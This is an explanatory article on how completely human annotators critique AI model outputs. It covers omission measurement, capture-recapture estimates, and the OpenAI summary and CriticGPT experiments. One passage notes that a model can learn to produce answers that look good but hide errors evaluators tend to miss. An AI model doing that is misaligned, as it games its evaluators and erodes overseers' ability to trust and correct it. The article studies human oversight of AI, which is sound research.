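# Can people write complete critiques of AI model outputs without help?

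## What a complete critique is and how omissions are counted

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people to judge what the models write. Much of this work is for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the language model is trained further to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A rating doesn't explain what is wrong with a bad answer, so developers also ask for critiques, which are written accounts of the problems in a particular answer. Researchers call the people who write critiques labelers, contractors or raters. Here, "annotator" means anyone paid to judge or criticise model outputs.

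An omission is a real flaw in the answer that the critique does not mention. Omissions are hard to study because nothing in the critique shows what is missing. How often people leave out serious flaws has become a practical question as models write longer and more technical answers, and as some developers show annotators model-written critiques to work from. Annotators are assisted if they see such critiques of the answer they are reviewing, and unaided if they write without AI-generated suggestions, even if they consult reference works or run the code.

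### What annotators do and what becomes of their critiques

The annotator receives a question and a model's answer, checks the answer against any available source material, and writes down any flaws. In an example from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), the question concerns the setting of a short story about a quiet king who does all the work himself. The model's summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, but the story's closing words reveal that the king is a character in the video game Minecraft. The critique is that the summary should mention the video game, and a revised summary does. Critiques of code usually follow a stricter format. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a critique is a set of comments, each attached to a quoted passage of the program.

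The most direct use of a critique is to revise the answer. For the dataset in *HelpSteer3* (2025), three to five annotators wrote free-text feedback on each task, and a separate pool of annotators edited the answers to fit the feedback. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, by Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), a model drafts a caption for a video clip, a trained expert writes what is wrong or missing and how to fix it, and the model writes a new caption. The expert then amends the critique until the caption is accurate. This loop, which most annotation projects lack, gives the expert a second chance to notice what they missed on the first reading.

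The same critiques also serve as training data. Cen and colleagues keep each draft, critique and revised caption as a triplet and use the triplets to train a model that writes, scores and criticises captions. The HelpSteer3 team likewise trained one model to give feedback and another to edit.

Human critiques can also be used to score other critiques. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 12,000 comparisons of two answers with human critiques and 48,000 with only a verdict on which answer was better. It trains a model on the human critiques to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. A checking model then marks each key point as matched, missing or incorrect in another model's critique, and the marks become part of the reward for the model that wrote the critique. This use, like the others, treats the annotator's list of flaws as if it were the real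 list.

### Three standards of completeness

A "complete" critique can mean one that mentions every flaw, every severe flaw, or every severe flaw a careful reader could see. A severe flaw makes the answer wrong, unsafe or unfit for its purpose. For example, if a sorting function loses the last item, that is a severe flaw, while a clumsily named variable is a minor one.

Requiring a critique to list every flaw is too strict to be useful. Almost any long answer contains phrasing that could be better, and there is no agreed point where the list of minor faults ends. An annotator who tried to meet this standard would also fill the critique with nitpicks (true but unimportant complaints), and the reader would have to search through them for the serious points.

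Critiques should be required to include every severe flaw when the goal is to judge whether an answer is safe to use, because a security hole does the same damage whether or not anyone on the review team had the knowledge to spot it. As a test of the annotator, though, this standard mixes up how well they read with whether they had the necessary knowledge. If a program fails because of an undocumented quirk in an obscure library, the omission is evidence of how hard the task was and who was hired for it, but it is little evidence of how well the annotator read.

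A fair test of an annotator therefore counts only severe flaws that a careful reader could have seen with the time and materials available. McAleese and colleagues use a similar standard when they count a critique as comprehensive if it omits no clear and severe issue, even if it leaves out many minor ones. But which flaws are "clear" depends on who the careful reader is. If the reader is another annotator from the same pool, annotators aren't faulted for missing flaws that nobody in the pool knows enough to see. If the reader is a specialist, the test again measures whether the annotator was hired with the right expertise more than how carefully they read. Researchers mostly settle this with a practical rule, such as counting only flaws that someone has already pointed out.

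### Precision and recall

Precision and recall, two measures borrowed from research on search engines, describe how well a critique matches the flaws in an answer. Precision is the share of the critique's points that are true, so it falls when the critique reports a flaw the answer does not have (a hallucinated problem). Recall is the share of the answer's flaws, or of those on a reference list, that the critique mentions, so each omission lowers it.

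Suppose an answer has two severe flaws and three minor ones, and a critique correctly identifies only the three minor ones. Its precision is 3/3, or 1.0, and its recall is 3/5, or 0.6, but its recall on the severe flaws is 0/2, or zero. Many studies combine precision and recall into the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here F1 is 0.75, which is a respectable score, but someone who fixed only what the critique identified would leave both severe flaws in the answer. A study's recall figure therefore doesn't show whether critiques are comprehensive unless the study separates severe flaws from minor ones.

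The counting rules also differ between studies. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) splits each critique into the smallest statements that make sense alone, then computes precision over those statements and recall over the statements in a reference. Li and colleagues compute both over their list of key points. If m points are matched, u are missing and e are misstated, precision is m/(m+e) and recall is m/(m+u+e). A hallucinated problem unrelated to the listed key points therefore lowers neither score, so the two papers measure precision differently.

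Precision and recall also trade off against each other. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques that make more claims are more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain nitpicks and hallucinated problems. They illustrate this with two critiques of the same buggy program. One describes the serious bug correctly but adds a false claim, while the other makes two minor complaints, both correct. The second critique has higher precision, but most people who had to fix the program would want the first.

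### How quickly the chance of completeness falls

An annotator can be good at noticing flaws and still rarely write a complete critique. If an answer has K severe flaws and the annotator notices each independently with probability p, the chance of mentioning them all is p^K. With three flaws and p = 0.7, this is 0.34. To write a complete critique 90% of the time, the annotator would need to notice each of the three flaws with a probability of about 0.97.

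On the same assumption, adding annotators makes a complete critique much more likely. Each annotator misses a given flaw with probability 1−p, so at least one of n annotators catches it with probability 1−(1−p)^n. For two annotators with p = 0.7, that is 0.91 for each flaw and 0.91^3, or about 0.75, for all three. The table gives the chance that the critique is complete when one annotator writes it, or when two write separately and someone merges their lists.

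| Chance of noticing each flaw | One annotator, 3 flaws | One annotator, 5 flaws | Two annotators, 3 flaws | Two annotators, 5 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Software engineering offers a rough guide to which row is realistic. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review in which inspections found, on average, 57% of the defects in code and design documents. An inspection usually involves more than one reader, so 57% is hardly a pessimistic figure for a single annotator.

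The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that annotators notice flaws independently. Annotators from the same pool have similar training and tend to overlook the same things. In an extreme case, everyone sees the same seven flaws in ten and nobody sees the other three. The average chance of noticing a flaw is still 0.7, but a second annotator adds nothing. In a milder case, annotators notice half of all flaws with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.45, which again averages 0.7. Two annotators together then catch 85% of flaws, not 91%, and the chance of catching all three of three randomly picked flaws drops from 0.75 to 0.61. Shared blind spots are hard to see in one annotator's work, but they show when a project adds a second annotator and catches fewer flaws than the formula predicted.

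Differences between annotators, by contrast, raise the share of complete critiques above p^K. If 70% of annotators noticed every flaw and 30% noticed none, the average chance of noticing each flaw would be 0.7, and 70% of critiques would be complete, about double what p^K gives. The formula is best used as a benchmark, because the real share depends on whether misses are concentrated in certain flaws or in certain people.

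### Four ways to learn what a critique left out

Measuring recall requires a list of the flaws there were to find. The most certain list comes from planted flaws, which are errors that researchers put into a text or program on purpose. McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. This gives an exact count of the planted flaws but leaves out any the code already had. The larger worry is that planted flaws are unlike natural ones, and the evidence conflicts on whether they are easier or harder to find. McAleese and colleagues found that their inserted bugs were more severe, and harder for people to catch, than natural bugs that an annotator had already reported. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect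 Content*, cite an older objection from software testing that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones. The difference probably comes from how people choose the errors. McAleese and colleagues asked their programmers to check that a model critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which removes the obvious ones. Researchers can also put back mistakes that people really made, as the experimenters did with the requirements documents that Briand and colleagues analysed.

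Using a second annotator to find omissions avoids tampering with the answer. Any real flaw that only the second annotator reports is an omission by the first. An ordinary reader could also see that flaw, which suits the comprehensiveness standard well. However, flaws that both annotators overlook are never counted, so measured recall is too high and the list leans towards flaws that are easy to notice. When the two disagree, someone must also decide whether the first annotator missed a flaw or the second imagined one.

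A reference critique is a critique that researchers treat as the full list of flaws when they score others. It makes scoring easy and repeatable, but if the reference misses a severe flaw, other critiques lose nothing for missing it too and gain no recall for finding it. Sun and colleagues define the reference as an ideal critique, accurate and thorough, but they had GPT-4 write it because human references would have taken too much work. Two postgraduate students gave these references an average of 6.56 on a seven-point scale, which is some evidence of their quality but can't reveal flaws that neither the model nor the students noticed. Matching points to the reference introduces further error. On a sample of 100 statements, a postgraduate who had not taken part in the annotation agreed with the settled labels on whether a critique covered a point only 85 to 86% of the time.

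The easiest method is to ask a rater directly whether the critique is complete. McAleese and colleagues did this with a seven-point question about whether the critique had missed any clear and severe problem. But a rater who doesn't see the flaws a critique missed will call it complete. Suppose an output has three severe flaws, and the writer and rater each notice any given flaw independently with probability 0.7. A flaw counts against the critique only if the writer misses it and the rater sees it, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. The rater will therefore pass the critique as complete with probability 0.79^3, or 0.49, although the probability that it is complete is only 0.7^3, or 0.34. If the writer and rater miss exactly the same flaws, the rater will pass every critique.

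McAleese and colleagues knew of this problem and list it among their reasons for planting bugs. In their evaluations, they showed raters a description of the known bug. Raters agreed with each other considerably more on whether a critique included that bug than on whether it was comprehensive. The description helps raters check for the known bug but not for any others. McAleese and colleagues also report that annotators tended to rate their own critiques more generously than independent raters did. Self-assessment would therefore make the upward bias worse, so the evaluation barred people from rating their own work.

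### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

A researcher can compare two annotators' separate lists of flaws to estimate how many flaws both missed. The technique, called capture-recapture, comes from biology, where researchers catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. The share of the second batch that carries marks is an estimate of the share of the population caught the first time. Software engineers adopted the idea in the 1970s, first by seeding programs with artificial defects and then by comparing the defects two testers found.

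Suppose annotator A finds 6 flaws, annotator B finds 5, and 3 flaws appear on both lists. B found 3 of A's 6, which suggests that B catches about half of all flaws, so the total would be about 10. In general, the estimated total is A's count times B's count divided by the overlap, here 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. The two lists together contain 8 different flaws, so an estimated 2 remain unseen. El-Emam and Laitenberger calculate the same 2 directly by multiplying the number of flaws only A found (3) by the number only B found (2) and dividing by the overlap (3).

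With counts this small, the estimate is very sensitive to the number of shared flaws. One fewer would raise it from 10 to 15, and one more would lower it to 7.5. If the lists share no flaws, the formula fails because it divides by zero. A correction by the statistician Chapman adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, so it gives a number even when there is no overlap. Here it gives (7 × 6) / 4 − 1 = 9.5.

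The more serious problem is that the estimate is usually too low. It treats overlap as a measure of how thoroughly the annotators searched, which is valid only if all flaws are equally easy to find. Obvious flaws appear on both lists even when both annotators read superficially. If an answer has 12 flaws, of which 4 are obvious to everyone and 8 are subtle ones that each annotator notices with probability 0.25, each annotator finds 6 flaws on average. The expected overlap is 4.5 flaws, including the 4 obvious ones, so the formula gives 6 × 6 / 4.5 = 8 flaws instead of 12. Together the annotators find 7.5 flaws on average, so the estimate suggests that they are nearly done when 4.5 subtle flaws remain.

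The size of the error depends on how much the flaws vary in visibility. If two annotators find the same flaws easy or hard to detect, the estimate tends towards N/(1+c²), where N is the true number of flaws and c is the standard deviation of the detection probabilities divided by their mean. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated the two-reader case with 30 defects per document and 1,000 inspections for each condition. For equally capable readers, the basic formula's median estimate was about 3% too low when all the defects were easy to see, 30% too low when a third were hard, and 57% too low when two thirds were hard. The expression predicts errors of 26% and 51% for the two mixed cases. These are close to the simulated results, which suggests that uneven visibility accounts for most of the shortfall.

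Real inspections show the same tendency. Briand and colleagues took requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects, each read by six to eight professionals, and formed teams of two to six from these readers to test different estimators. The estimates were generally too low, and no estimator was accurate enough to recommend for fewer than four readers. For four or more, they favour one that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found underestimation and tried to correct for it with a factor based on past experience. El-Emam and Laitenberger did find Chapman's version useful for pairs of readers, but for the more modest purpose of deciding whether a document needs another inspection, which can be decided correctly even when the estimate is wrong.

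Critiques of model answers often have only two annotators, so a capture-recapture figure is best read as a probable minimum. But it can also be too high. If one annotator looks for factual errors and the other for security holes, their lists will hardly overlap, which inflates the estimate. It is also inflated if two people describe one flaw in different words and whoever compares the lists counts it twice, or if hallucinated problems stay on the lists. Briand and colleagues knew every defect in advance and had two people merge duplicate reports. With free-text critiques of a natural answer, deciding which problems are real and which descriptions refer to the same flaw takes judgement.

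## An experiment in which annotators looked for every flaw in a summary

The first direct measurement of what unaided annotators leave out comes from Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI. They were testing whether model-written critiques help people review summaries, and the results from their comparison group, which worked without this help, show how much people miss when they work alone. The study used models from 2022 that are now long out of date. Their age matters for the results with assistance, but much less for the unaided results on human-written summaries, because no model wrote or reviewed those summaries.

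### How the experiment worked

Each task started with a passage and a question about one aspect of it, such as measures against the coronavirus. The answer was a summary of up to a paragraph. The passages were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web articles (mostly news) of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, or very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Saunders and colleagues chose long passages because they expected assistance to make more difference there, so the unaided annotators had a harder task than usual.

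Every question had three summaries. A model wrote one, an annotator wrote another in good faith, and the same annotator wrote a third that was deliberately misleading. The annotator was asked to give the misleading summary a severe flaw that made it clearly wrong but would take a reader a long time to discover. The summary could contradict a hard-to-find part of the passage or leave out an important detail that was easy to overlook. In one misleading summary, Israeli soldiers come to take Yafa's mother, although in the passage they take her father. The annotator then described the planted flaw in a critique.

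Six annotators worked on each question, one for each combination of summary type and assistance, and none of them had seen the passage before. They were contractors fluent in English, and OpenAI paid them by the hour with no time limit. They were asked to write as many different critiques as they could think of, and to take enough time to cover all possible critiques at least 90% of the time, but also to read only as much of the passage as they needed. They rated each summary from 1 to 7 and labelled each critique by category and severity. The severity levels were minor, medium, major and critical, each meant to be about twice as severe as the one below.

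Assisted annotators also saw up to eight critiques by the model, with those it scored as most helpful at the top. They could copy any critique into their own list with one click and then edit it.

### What unaided annotators left out

| Measure | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries that drew at least one critique | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries (out of 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
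| Planted flaws found in misleading summaries | 27 ± 5% | 45 ± 5% |
| Valid points per misleading summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Share of points on misleading summaries that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Unaided annotators found no flaws in 46% of the model's summaries, compared with 22% for assisted annotators. If the assisted critiques were sound, unaided annotators missed every flaw in about a quarter of the summaries.

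The ratings fit this explanation. When OpenAI collected its training data, annotators had to write a critique for any answer they rated below 7. If the same rule applied here, the 46% of summaries without a critique all scored 7, and the others must have averaged about 4.4 to give an overall average of 5.6. The same calculation for assisted annotators gives an average of about 4.3 for the summaries they criticised. Assistance therefore seems to have lowered the ratings mainly by reducing the number of undeserved perfect scores, rather than by making annotators much harsher about the summaries they criticised.

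Undeserved perfect scores are also a problem for anyone who reuses the data that OpenAI released with the paper. The data contains about 17,000 critique tasks on topic-based summaries and nearly 22,000 on other summaries and question answering. An answer counts as flawless if the annotator wrote no critique of it. By that rule, over 30% of the best model's outputs were flawless, compared with less than 15% of the weakest model's. The best model probably wrote better summaries, but its remaining flaws may also have been harder to notice, and the labels don't show how much each contributed to the difference. OpenAI also released the records of the assistance experiment, including the critiques that annotators saw, used and wrote, and the descriptions of the planted flaws.

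On the misleading summaries, unaided annotators found the planted flaw only 27% of the time. Annotators with assistance found it 18 percentage points more often, but still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The ranges in the table are one standard error either way, so the gap between the two groups is about 2.5 times its own standard error and unlikely to be due to chance.

The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether the other points in the critiques were valid. Based on the table, unaided annotators made about 0.85 points per summary (0.62 divided by 0.73) and assisted annotators about 1.35. Roughly two thirds of the extra half a point was valid. Unaided annotators made 65% as many valid points as assisted annotators did. The assisted critiques were far from complete, so the unaided critiques must have contained less than 65% of all the valid points that could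 be made.

These totals mix severe flaws with trivial ones. Across all the summaries, assisted annotators wrote about 50% more critiques. They wrote more at every level of severity, but the increase was smaller for major and critical critiques than for minor ones. The 50% figure therefore overstates how many severe flaws the unaided annotators missed.

Complaints about missing content increased the most, while complaints about accuracy increased modestly. This makes sense, because an annotator can check a statement against the relevant part of the passage, but has to know what else the passage contains to notice missing content. However, most of the model's critiques were about missing content, so the increase in those complaints may partly reflect what the model was good at pointing out.

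The unaided annotators missed more flaws, but not because they stopped sooner. In an earlier trial, unaided annotators spent an average of 6.27 minutes on each summary and wrote an average of 0.74 critiques per summary. Annotators who saw eight model critiques wrote 1.31 in 6.26 minutes, and those who saw four wrote 1.06 in 5.82 minutes.

### How many annotators it takes to catch a planted flaw

If annotators miss flaws independently, a detection rate of 27% means that a project would need eight unaided annotators per summary to catch a given planted flaw more than 90% of the time. Seven would catch it 89% of the time, and eight 92%. The project would need six if the true rate were one standard error higher than 27%, or ten if it were one standard error lower.

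At the assisted rate of 45%, four annotators would be enough. Two unaided annotators would together catch 47% of planted flaws, about the same as one assisted annotator.

Eight is probably too few, because some planted flaws must have been easier to find than others. Only one unaided annotator reviewed each misleading summary, so the experiment can't show how often annotators miss the same flaws. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of summary quality would be especially unreliable if annotators miss flaws systematically and not just by chance.

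Another of their trials suggests that people don't all miss the same flaws. In it, annotators compared summaries, and the researchers treated the combined judgement of five unaided people as the correct answer. Single annotators agreed with that answer significantly more often when they could read critiques written by other people. Those critiques would hardly have helped if everyone had already noticed the same things. Critiques written by the model improved agreement only slightly, within the range of noise.

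### Do people miss clear flaws or only hidden ones?

The 27% figure is best taken as a detection rate for severe flaws that take patience to find. The writers hid the flaws on purpose, so the figure doesn't estimate how often people miss obvious flaws, and most natural flaws are probably easier to find. Still, the annotators had the passage containing the evidence open and had no time limit, and OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes topic-based summarisation as a task that isn't difficult for people. A careful reader could have found most of the planted flaws, so they count under the standard of fairness from the previous section.

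Natural flaws may also become as hard to find as planted ones over time. Saunders and colleagues point out that if evaluators don't check carefully, a model can learn to produce answers that look good but contain errors people tend to overlook.

A more serious problem is the instruction to read only as much of the passage as necessary. It conflicts with the instruction to cover all possible critiques, because an annotator who skips half the passage can't know whether that half contradicts the summary. OpenAI says people need about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, reading the whole passage would take 6 to 12 minutes. Many annotators therefore probably read selectively and missed some flaws because of the instructions rather than any limit on their ability. None of the six conditions required a full reading, so the size of this effect is unknown.

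The result is still relevant despite the instruction, because people paid to review long documents have reasons to skim even when nobody tells them to. Skimming can also make them report errors that aren't there. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), crowd workers marked errors in generated summaries, and only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks. In-house experts then checked 20 marked passages for each type of error and found that slightly over half contained no error. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a piece of information in a long source marked it as wrong.

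Assisted annotators may also have accepted weak points because the model suggested them. They edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used. They used about as many model critiques as the unaided annotators wrote, so they must have written only about half as many of their own. Saunders and colleagues admit that some of the critiques found with assistance were nitpicks. Weak critiques could explain part of the increase from 54% to 78% on the model-written summaries, where the researchers had no list of known flaws. The results on planted flaws don't have this problem, because an annotator can't find a specific known flaw by agreeing with bad suggestions.

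Annotators working without help seem to have missed mostly flaws that they or their colleagues could recognise. OpenAI trained the critique model to imitate critiques from the same pool of annotators, and the researchers thought the model was unlikely to produce a critique that no annotator would have written.

In the same paper, annotators rated individual critiques written by people as helpful substantially more often than those written by the best model. This comparison only included answers in which people had already found a flaw, so it left out those where they had missed everything. It also measured whether each critique was valid and useful, which is closer to precision than to recall. A person's critique can be better than any one of the model's eight critiques even if those eight together cover more of the flaws.

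### Whether later experiments show the same pattern

McAleese and colleagues later made the same comparison for code, but few researchers have repeated it for prose. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), a paper on whether web search results help people spot false statements by models, describes research on human detection of such statements as limited. In most of the newer experiments, people give a verdict on one claim or question rather than a list of flaws.

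The closest match is a fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, obtained high-quality labels of "accurate" or "inaccurate" for 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. They then recruited 475 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants, to judge the sentences without AI assistance. Participants could research the claims online. On average, their individual judgements were correct 75.1% of the time.

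The remaining 24.9% includes accurate sentences that people marked as inaccurate and cases where they couldn't decide, so it isn't an omission rate. But the task was easier than writing a critique in one respect, because the participants knew which sentence to check, while an annotator writing a critique first has to suspect that something is wrong with a sentence. People can therefore fail to identify false statements even when they don't have to search for them.

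The same data suggest that people often make the same mistakes. Each sentence had an average of 5.5 judgements. If five people were each right 75.1% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 90% of the time, but the actual majority was right only 80.6% of the time. Shared mistakes are another reason to doubt that eight annotators would be enough to find the planted flaws.

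Jain and colleagues next tested nine kinds of assistance from an AI fact-checker, focusing on 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence in its verdict was lowest. Unaided participants were right about these sentences 69.3% of the time. Accuracy rose significantly, to 73.3%, only when participants saw search results and quoted evidence without the AI's reasoning or verdict. Participants who saw the AI's verdict with its reasoning or confidence did worse than unaided participants on the sentences the AI had got wrong.

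The benefit of the evidence disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of people, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference on the hard ones. Unaided participants still misjudged about one sentence in six. A benefit from assistance shows that unaided people missed some errors, but the lack of a benefit doesn't show that they caught everything, since both groups may have missed the same errors.

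Two studies from 2026 cover a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) mostly used questions that test knowledge, reasoning and reading, along with some deception-detection tasks. When OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was unsure of an answer, people saw its two most likely answers, each with an explanation. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mainly because people adopted the model's correct suggestions, not because they caught its errors.

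Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, which included factual questions, possible deception and potentially unsafe plans by AI agents. The most common answer among three people was correct 62.5% of the time without assistance, 61.7% when people saw up to three candidate answers from a model, and 64.5% when a model split the task into smaller questions and filled in many of the answers. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so they don't show that the assistance caused the differences.

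The overall averages hide a large difference between items that the model got right and items that it got wrong:

| Type of assistance | Change in accuracy where the model was right | Change where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and evidence, fact-checking | +8.0 points | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| Two candidate answers, mixed questions | +17.4 points | +5.3 points (not significant) |
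| Up to three candidate answers, safety tasks | +7.3 points | −16.1 points |
| Smaller questions with suggested answers, safety tasks | +11.5 points | −14.4 points |

In the study by Shi and colleagues, the unsafe plans are the closest thing to severe flaws. Unaided groups recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans as unsafe. The rate was lower with either kind of assistance: 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with smaller questions. The unaided groups did far better than the unaided annotators who looked for planted flaws in summaries, but they were answering a direct question about safety, and each result combines the answers of three people.

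Two other studies are relevant, but neither can show what share of flaws people miss when they critique model outputs. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), teaching assistants who used AI suggestions while giving feedback reported that the suggestions identified mistakes they had overlooked. But the mistakes were in student writing, and this finding is based only on the assistants' own reports. In *ExCritique* (2026), Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque asked 16 AI researchers and practitioners to look for problems in model-written explanations of images. The participants identified more potential problems with an interactive visual display than with a spreadsheet, but both versions included automated quality scores, so nobody worked unaided.

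The later experiments support the finding that unaided people miss many errors, but not a general claim that AI assistance fixes this. The type of assistance probably explains much of the difference in results. Saunders and colleagues gave annotators specific complaints to check against the passage, and the evidence display that helped in the Google DeepMind experiment also gave people material to check. People can more easily adopt candidate answers and verdicts without checking them, so they often repeat the model's mistakes. Annotators in the summary experiment seemed to keep looking for flaws themselves when they had assistance. They made 0.24 valid and new points per misleading summary, compared with 0.18 for unaided annotators, although the difference is within the margin of error.

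## An experiment in which programmers reviewed model-written code

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues gave unaided annotators much better working conditions than the summary experiment had. They wanted to train and test CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that writes critiques of computer code, and they needed human critiques to compare with its critiques. Other annotators judged whether the human critiques left out clear and severe problems, so this experiment provides the most direct evidence on whether unaided annotators do so.

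### How annotators wrote and scored the critiques

The annotators came from the same pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, the language used in the tasks. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks. They declined only 4%, usually because a task was broken or not in English. They took a median of about fifty minutes to write a critique, which is a long time for such short programs. Answers in the closely related training data averaged between 310 and 400 tokens, or a few dozen lines of code.

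Annotators from the same pool then scored the critiques, four at a time, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They answered the question "Are there any clear and severe problems that the critique missed?" on a scale from 1 (missing problems) through 4 (unsure) to 7 (all problems mentioned). They also judged whether the critique pointed out a known bug, whether it contained a nitpick or a "fake problem", how concise it was, and how good it was overall compared with the other three.

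McAleese and colleagues calculated how often one kind of critique beat another by comparing scores within each set of four. A critique that scored 2 for completeness beat one that scored 1, even though the rater thought both had missed problems. Comparing within sets cancels out differences between strict and lenient raters, but a win rate only shows which critique is better, and both could still be incomplete.

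### Two sets of bugs

The researchers used a set of inserted bugs, which annotators had added to ChatGPT's code, and a set of detected bugs, which ChatGPT had produced itself and an annotator had already found.

The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find. CriticGPT had an advantage because it was trained on bugs of this kind. The researchers also tested ordinary ChatGPT, which had no such training, by asking it for a critique.

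The detected bugs are more natural, but they make human reviewers seem better at finding bugs than they are. The set includes a bug only if the original annotator gave the answer a low score and clearly described the problem, so it contains no bugs that everyone overlooks.

The size of this effect depends on how much bugs vary in visibility. Suppose annotators have an 80% chance of noticing each bug in the easier half of all severe bugs and a 20% chance for each bug in the harder half, so they catch 50% on average. Then 80% of the bugs a first annotator catches will be from the easier half. A second annotator will therefore catch 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of those bugs, but only 50% of all severe bugs.

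The paper's data fit this explanation. Raters judged human critiques comprehensive more often on the detected bugs than on the inserted ones. But neither set includes bugs that arose naturally in ChatGPT's code and that no annotator had caught, so the experiment can't show how often people miss the model's errors in ordinary use.

### What the human critiques left out

ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the annotators did. Raters also preferred the models' critiques to the human ones in more than 80% of comparisons on this set. The paper's text calls the gap in bugs caught substantial but gives no number for it, so the experiment has no equivalent of the 27% detection rate for planted flaws in summaries.

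The result for ordinary ChatGPT is more informative than the one for CriticGPT. CriticGPT may have done better than the annotators partly because it had learned what kinds of bugs annotators tend to plant, but ChatGPT had no such training. The unaided annotators must have missed many bugs that a general-purpose model from 2024 could point out.

The gap was smaller on the detected bugs, as the selection effect would predict:

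| Comparison on detected bugs | Win rate of the first critique | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against an unaided annotator | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Annotator assisted by CriticGPT against an unaided annotator | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

A 69% interval extends about one standard error on either side of the estimate. Both results against unaided annotators are more than four standard errors above 50%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

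These win rates measure overall quality. Human critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and hallucinated problems than the models' critiques, which should have helped them, because raters had instructions to favour accurate, concise critiques. The human critiques still lost more often than they won, probably because they left out things that raters considered important.

On the detected bugs, which another person had already noticed, assisted annotators' critiques scored substantially higher for completeness than those of unaided annotators. Unaided annotators therefore left out clear and severe problems often enough to make a measurable difference to the scores.

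Annotators assisted by CriticGPT wrote critiques that were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They started with its comments already filled in, and they often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. They mainly helped by removing some of CriticGPT's false or trivial complaints, so their critiques contained fewer of these than CriticGPT's but more than those of unaided annotators.

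McAleese and colleagues warn that style affects which critique people prefer and can make models look better than they are. A long, confident list may seem thorough even if some of its points are weak. This is a reason for caution about the win rates, but style can't explain the result on inserted bugs, where raters checked whether each critique mentioned a specific known problem.

The models also had an advantage because they made more claims. In its standard setting, CriticGPT averaged four comments per critique, and the researchers could raise or lower this number. A careful programmer who suspects a bug but can't confirm it may leave it out. The experiment therefore measured what annotators chose to report, which may be less than what they noticed. Someone relying on the critique to fix the program is no better off if the annotator noticed a bug but didn't report it.

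### Why the human critiques were incomplete

McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques in some detail and think three causes account for most of the gap. In order of importance, these are shorter reviews, missing domain knowledge and bugs that were hard to spot. The ranking is their judgement, and they don't report how many omissions they attribute to each cause.

Their evidence for the first cause is that annotators made fewer comments when they worked without a model's help, despite spending a median of fifty minutes on each critique. But a short review can also result from failing to notice bugs, since someone who sees only one bug will write only one comment, however willing they are to write more. Another annotator may find one fatal bug, decide that the answer is bad, and stop. Only the second annotator could write a more complete critique just by following stricter instructions.

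The paper's figures on critique length support the first cause less than they seem to. In the training data, human critiques averaged 126 tokens and model critiques of the same answers averaged 310. Dividing the total lengths by these averages gives about 7,300 human critiques and 22,000 model critiques for 7,300 answers, or one human and three model critiques per answer. This matches the training procedure, in which annotators compared three model critiques with a "gold critique" made from the descriptions of the inserted bugs. The 126-token average therefore almost certainly describes critiques by people who already knew what the bugs were. It shows that people can describe a known bug briefly, but it doesn't measure how much unaided annotators wrote when they had to look for bugs themselves.

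The second cause is a lack of knowledge about Python libraries and other specialised subjects. Five years of general experience doesn't guarantee that an annotator knows how a particular library handles an unusual input. Annotators are free to read manuals, but that helps only if they suspect there is something to look up. These omissions matter just as much to the program's user, but they are mostly a problem of assigning tasks to the right people.

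### Answers that a first annotator had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also checked a large part of ChatGPT's training data for flaws that annotators had missed. They took answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code, and had a version of CriticGPT critique each one. If the critique described a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer indicated that the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating.

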